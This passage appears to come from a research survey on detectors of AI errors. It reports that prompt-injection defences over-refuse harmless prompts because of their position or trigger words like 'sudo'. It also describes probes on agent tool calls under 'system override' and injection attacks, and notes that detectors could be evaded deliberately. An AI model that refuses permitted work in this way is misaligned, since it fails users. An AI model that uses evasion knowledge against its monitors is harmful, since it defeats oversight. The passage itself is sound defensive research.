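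In one test, the researchers put two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. Four defended models refused 1–6% of the first questions and 34–90% of the second. Undefended models refused at most 4% in either position. Attacks often come late in the prompt in the defences' training data, so the defended models had apparently learned to treat late position as a sign of an attack.

Individual words had a similar effect. Adding one string common in attacks, such as "sudo", to a harmless prompt increased false refusals by up to 50%, while a technical term of similar length did not. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by up to 40% when the topic was missing from the defences' training data. These defences had scored well on standard benchmarks because the attacks in those benchmarks have the features that the models had learned to reject.

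No one searched for the detectors' weak points in these experiments. Someone trying to avoid detection may be able to work out which clue a detector relies on and leave it out, so detectors could perform worse against deliberate evasion than on any held-out test. Fomin also distinguishes deliberate evasion from held-out performance and recommends testing it separately.

### Probes for wrong tool calls

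A probe can also stop working when the task stays the same but the operating conditions change. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent's next tool call will be wrong. The agents worked on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The probes were trained only on ordinary runs, then tested on new tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack.

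The table compares the AUROC of the probe with that of token entropy, on ordinary runs and under the "system override" attack. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty over the words of the tool call, and it needs no training.

| Model | Probe, ordinary | Entropy, ordinary | Probe, override | Entropy, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
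| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

For Qwen2.5 14B, the probe fell below chance under the override, so it tended to rank correct calls as more suspicious than wrong ones. Entropy's performance did not fall. Under the other two attacks, which put malicious text into the data or tools that the agent uses, the same probe did slightly better than in ordinary runs, scoring 0.702 and 0.731. The study does not establish why the probe failed only under the override.

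These results are only limited evidence against probes in general. There were only 1,027 training examples across the three models, which is few for probes with thousands of input coordinates, and the probes were mediocre even in ordinary runs. The comparison also favours entropy, which is measured over the finished tool call, while the probe uses the activation just before the call begins. Six of the 72 comparisons between the probe and simpler signals remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and all six were for the 14B model under the override.

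### Features that take part in the computation

A clue may fail to transfer because the model never used it to produce the answer. Features the model does use might be more reliable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this.

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A systematic way to solve it is to work out two intermediate facts, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Earlier research had shown that a language model computes these facts, and the researchers used an existing search method to locate them in the activations of Llama 3 8B. The method learns a matrix $Q$ whose rows span a small part of activation space. It then copies that part from a source prompt into a base prompt,

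$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}},$$

and adjusts $Q$ until the answer changes as one would expect if only that fact had changed.

Their main detector, counterfactual simulation, uses the same copying step on new prompts. Suppose a prompt gives prices in lira and asks whether 3 lies between 5 and 10. The detector copies the part of the activation that encodes "above the lower bound" into $k$ dollar prompts that the model correctly answers with "yes". If the model worked out that 3 is below 5, these answers should all change to "no". The score is the share that change as expected,

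$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = y_i^{*}\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer after copying and $y_i^{*}$ the expected one. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the fact properly, and that its answer to the lira prompt may be wrong. The detector needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

The researchers tested five tasks, each with two changes that don't affect the correct way to solve it. Counterfactual simulation was the best detector for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows three of the tasks. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

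| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| The same, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which of two people receives something | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| The same, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

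The ordinary probe was the best detector of wrong answers about prices until the currency changed. A probe trained on the part of the activations that encodes the intermediate facts helped less than the simulation did, with an AUROC of 0.693 after the change. Some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Features that affect the answer are therefore more promising for detecting errors, but they may not predict them.

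The advantage was largest on tasks with a known step-by-step solution. On exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers could identify only a small part of what the model does, and simulation beat confidence only after they added the distracting text. Simulation also needs $k$ extra runs for every answer it checks.

Counterfactual simulation would be harder to use on judges, because nobody has a verified account of how a model decides which of two essays is better. The closest candidate is the "latent evaluator" of Feldhus and colleagues, but copying its activations between prompts worked reliably in only one of their five models. A more basic problem is that counterfactual simulation detects departures from the model's usual method. In the price task, that method is correct, so a departure suggests an error. But a judge that prefers long answers makes its mistakes by following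 its usual method, so counterfactual simulation would not detect them.

### Five tests for a judge-failure detector

The studies above suggest five tests for any detector of wrong verdicts. Each rules out a different explanation for a good score, but a detector can pass some of them for trivial reasons.

Testing on a held-out benchmark shows whether the detector depends on recognising its training data. The results should be reported separately for each benchmark, because pooling them can produce an AUROC of 0.80 even when the detector can't tell correct judgments from errors within any one benchmark. But if shorter answers are better on both the old and the new benchmark, a detector that only measures length will still pass this test.

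Testing the detector on a type of cue held out of its training addresses that weakness. For example, it might be trained on verdicts distorted by length and flattery, then tested on verdicts distorted by a fake citation.

Testing on a held-out judge measures whether a detector can flag the errors of a judge that supplied none of its training labels. If it can, there would be no need to label verdicts for every new judge. But success would not show that the detector picks up anything specific to that judge, because different models tend to fail on the same difficult items, and a detector of difficulty would also succeed.

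A surface-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but with only simple features such as the length and position of the answers, the type of cue, the name of the benchmark and the judge's score. If it does as well as the probe, there is no reason to use the judge's activations.

Finally, a detector retrained on shuffled labels should perform at chance. This is the easiest of the five tests to pass, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the label, so even a probe that uses only length will fall to chance.

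The table shows how three of the main judge studies did. A dash means that the study's main results do not include the test.

| Test | Xu and colleagues | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Radharapu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Passed, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.83 | Mostly failed, beating the verdict on one of eight | Mixed: well calibrated on JudgeBench, poorly on RewardBench |
| Held-out cue | – | – | – |
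| Held-out judge | – | Mixed: accuracy up 0.08 on LLMBar, slightly down on two others | – |
| Surface-only baseline | Only an untrained text detector, at 0.63 | Beat length on LLMBar, lost to it on RewardBench 2 | – |
| Shuffled labels | – | Passed, falling to 0.507 | – |

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the most tests of this kind, which is partly why their study contains the most failures. They defend their probes against the length baseline by pointing out that a length classifier needs labels from the benchmark it scores, and that it drops to chance on JudgeBench, where length carries no signal. But the probes also need labels from the benchmark and do little better than chance on JudgeBench. The signal that remains on LLMBar without the surface features is a stronger defence of the probes.

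Mukherjee and Sitaram's test on held-out judges also shows how much a surface clue can inflate a result. A detector that used both activations and answer length raised an unseen judge's accuracy on LLMBar by 0.32. Without answer length, the gain was 0.08, and they base their claim on this smaller figure.

Two narrower studies also ran some of the tests. The probes in *Will the Judge Flip?* passed a test on a held-out benchmark, and Haldar and colleagues included a surface-only baseline and shuffled labels.

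The table has no results for held-out cues, although Xu and colleagues already have the activations and scores needed to test this. They could hold out each cue in turn, along with three benchmarks, without rerunning the judge.
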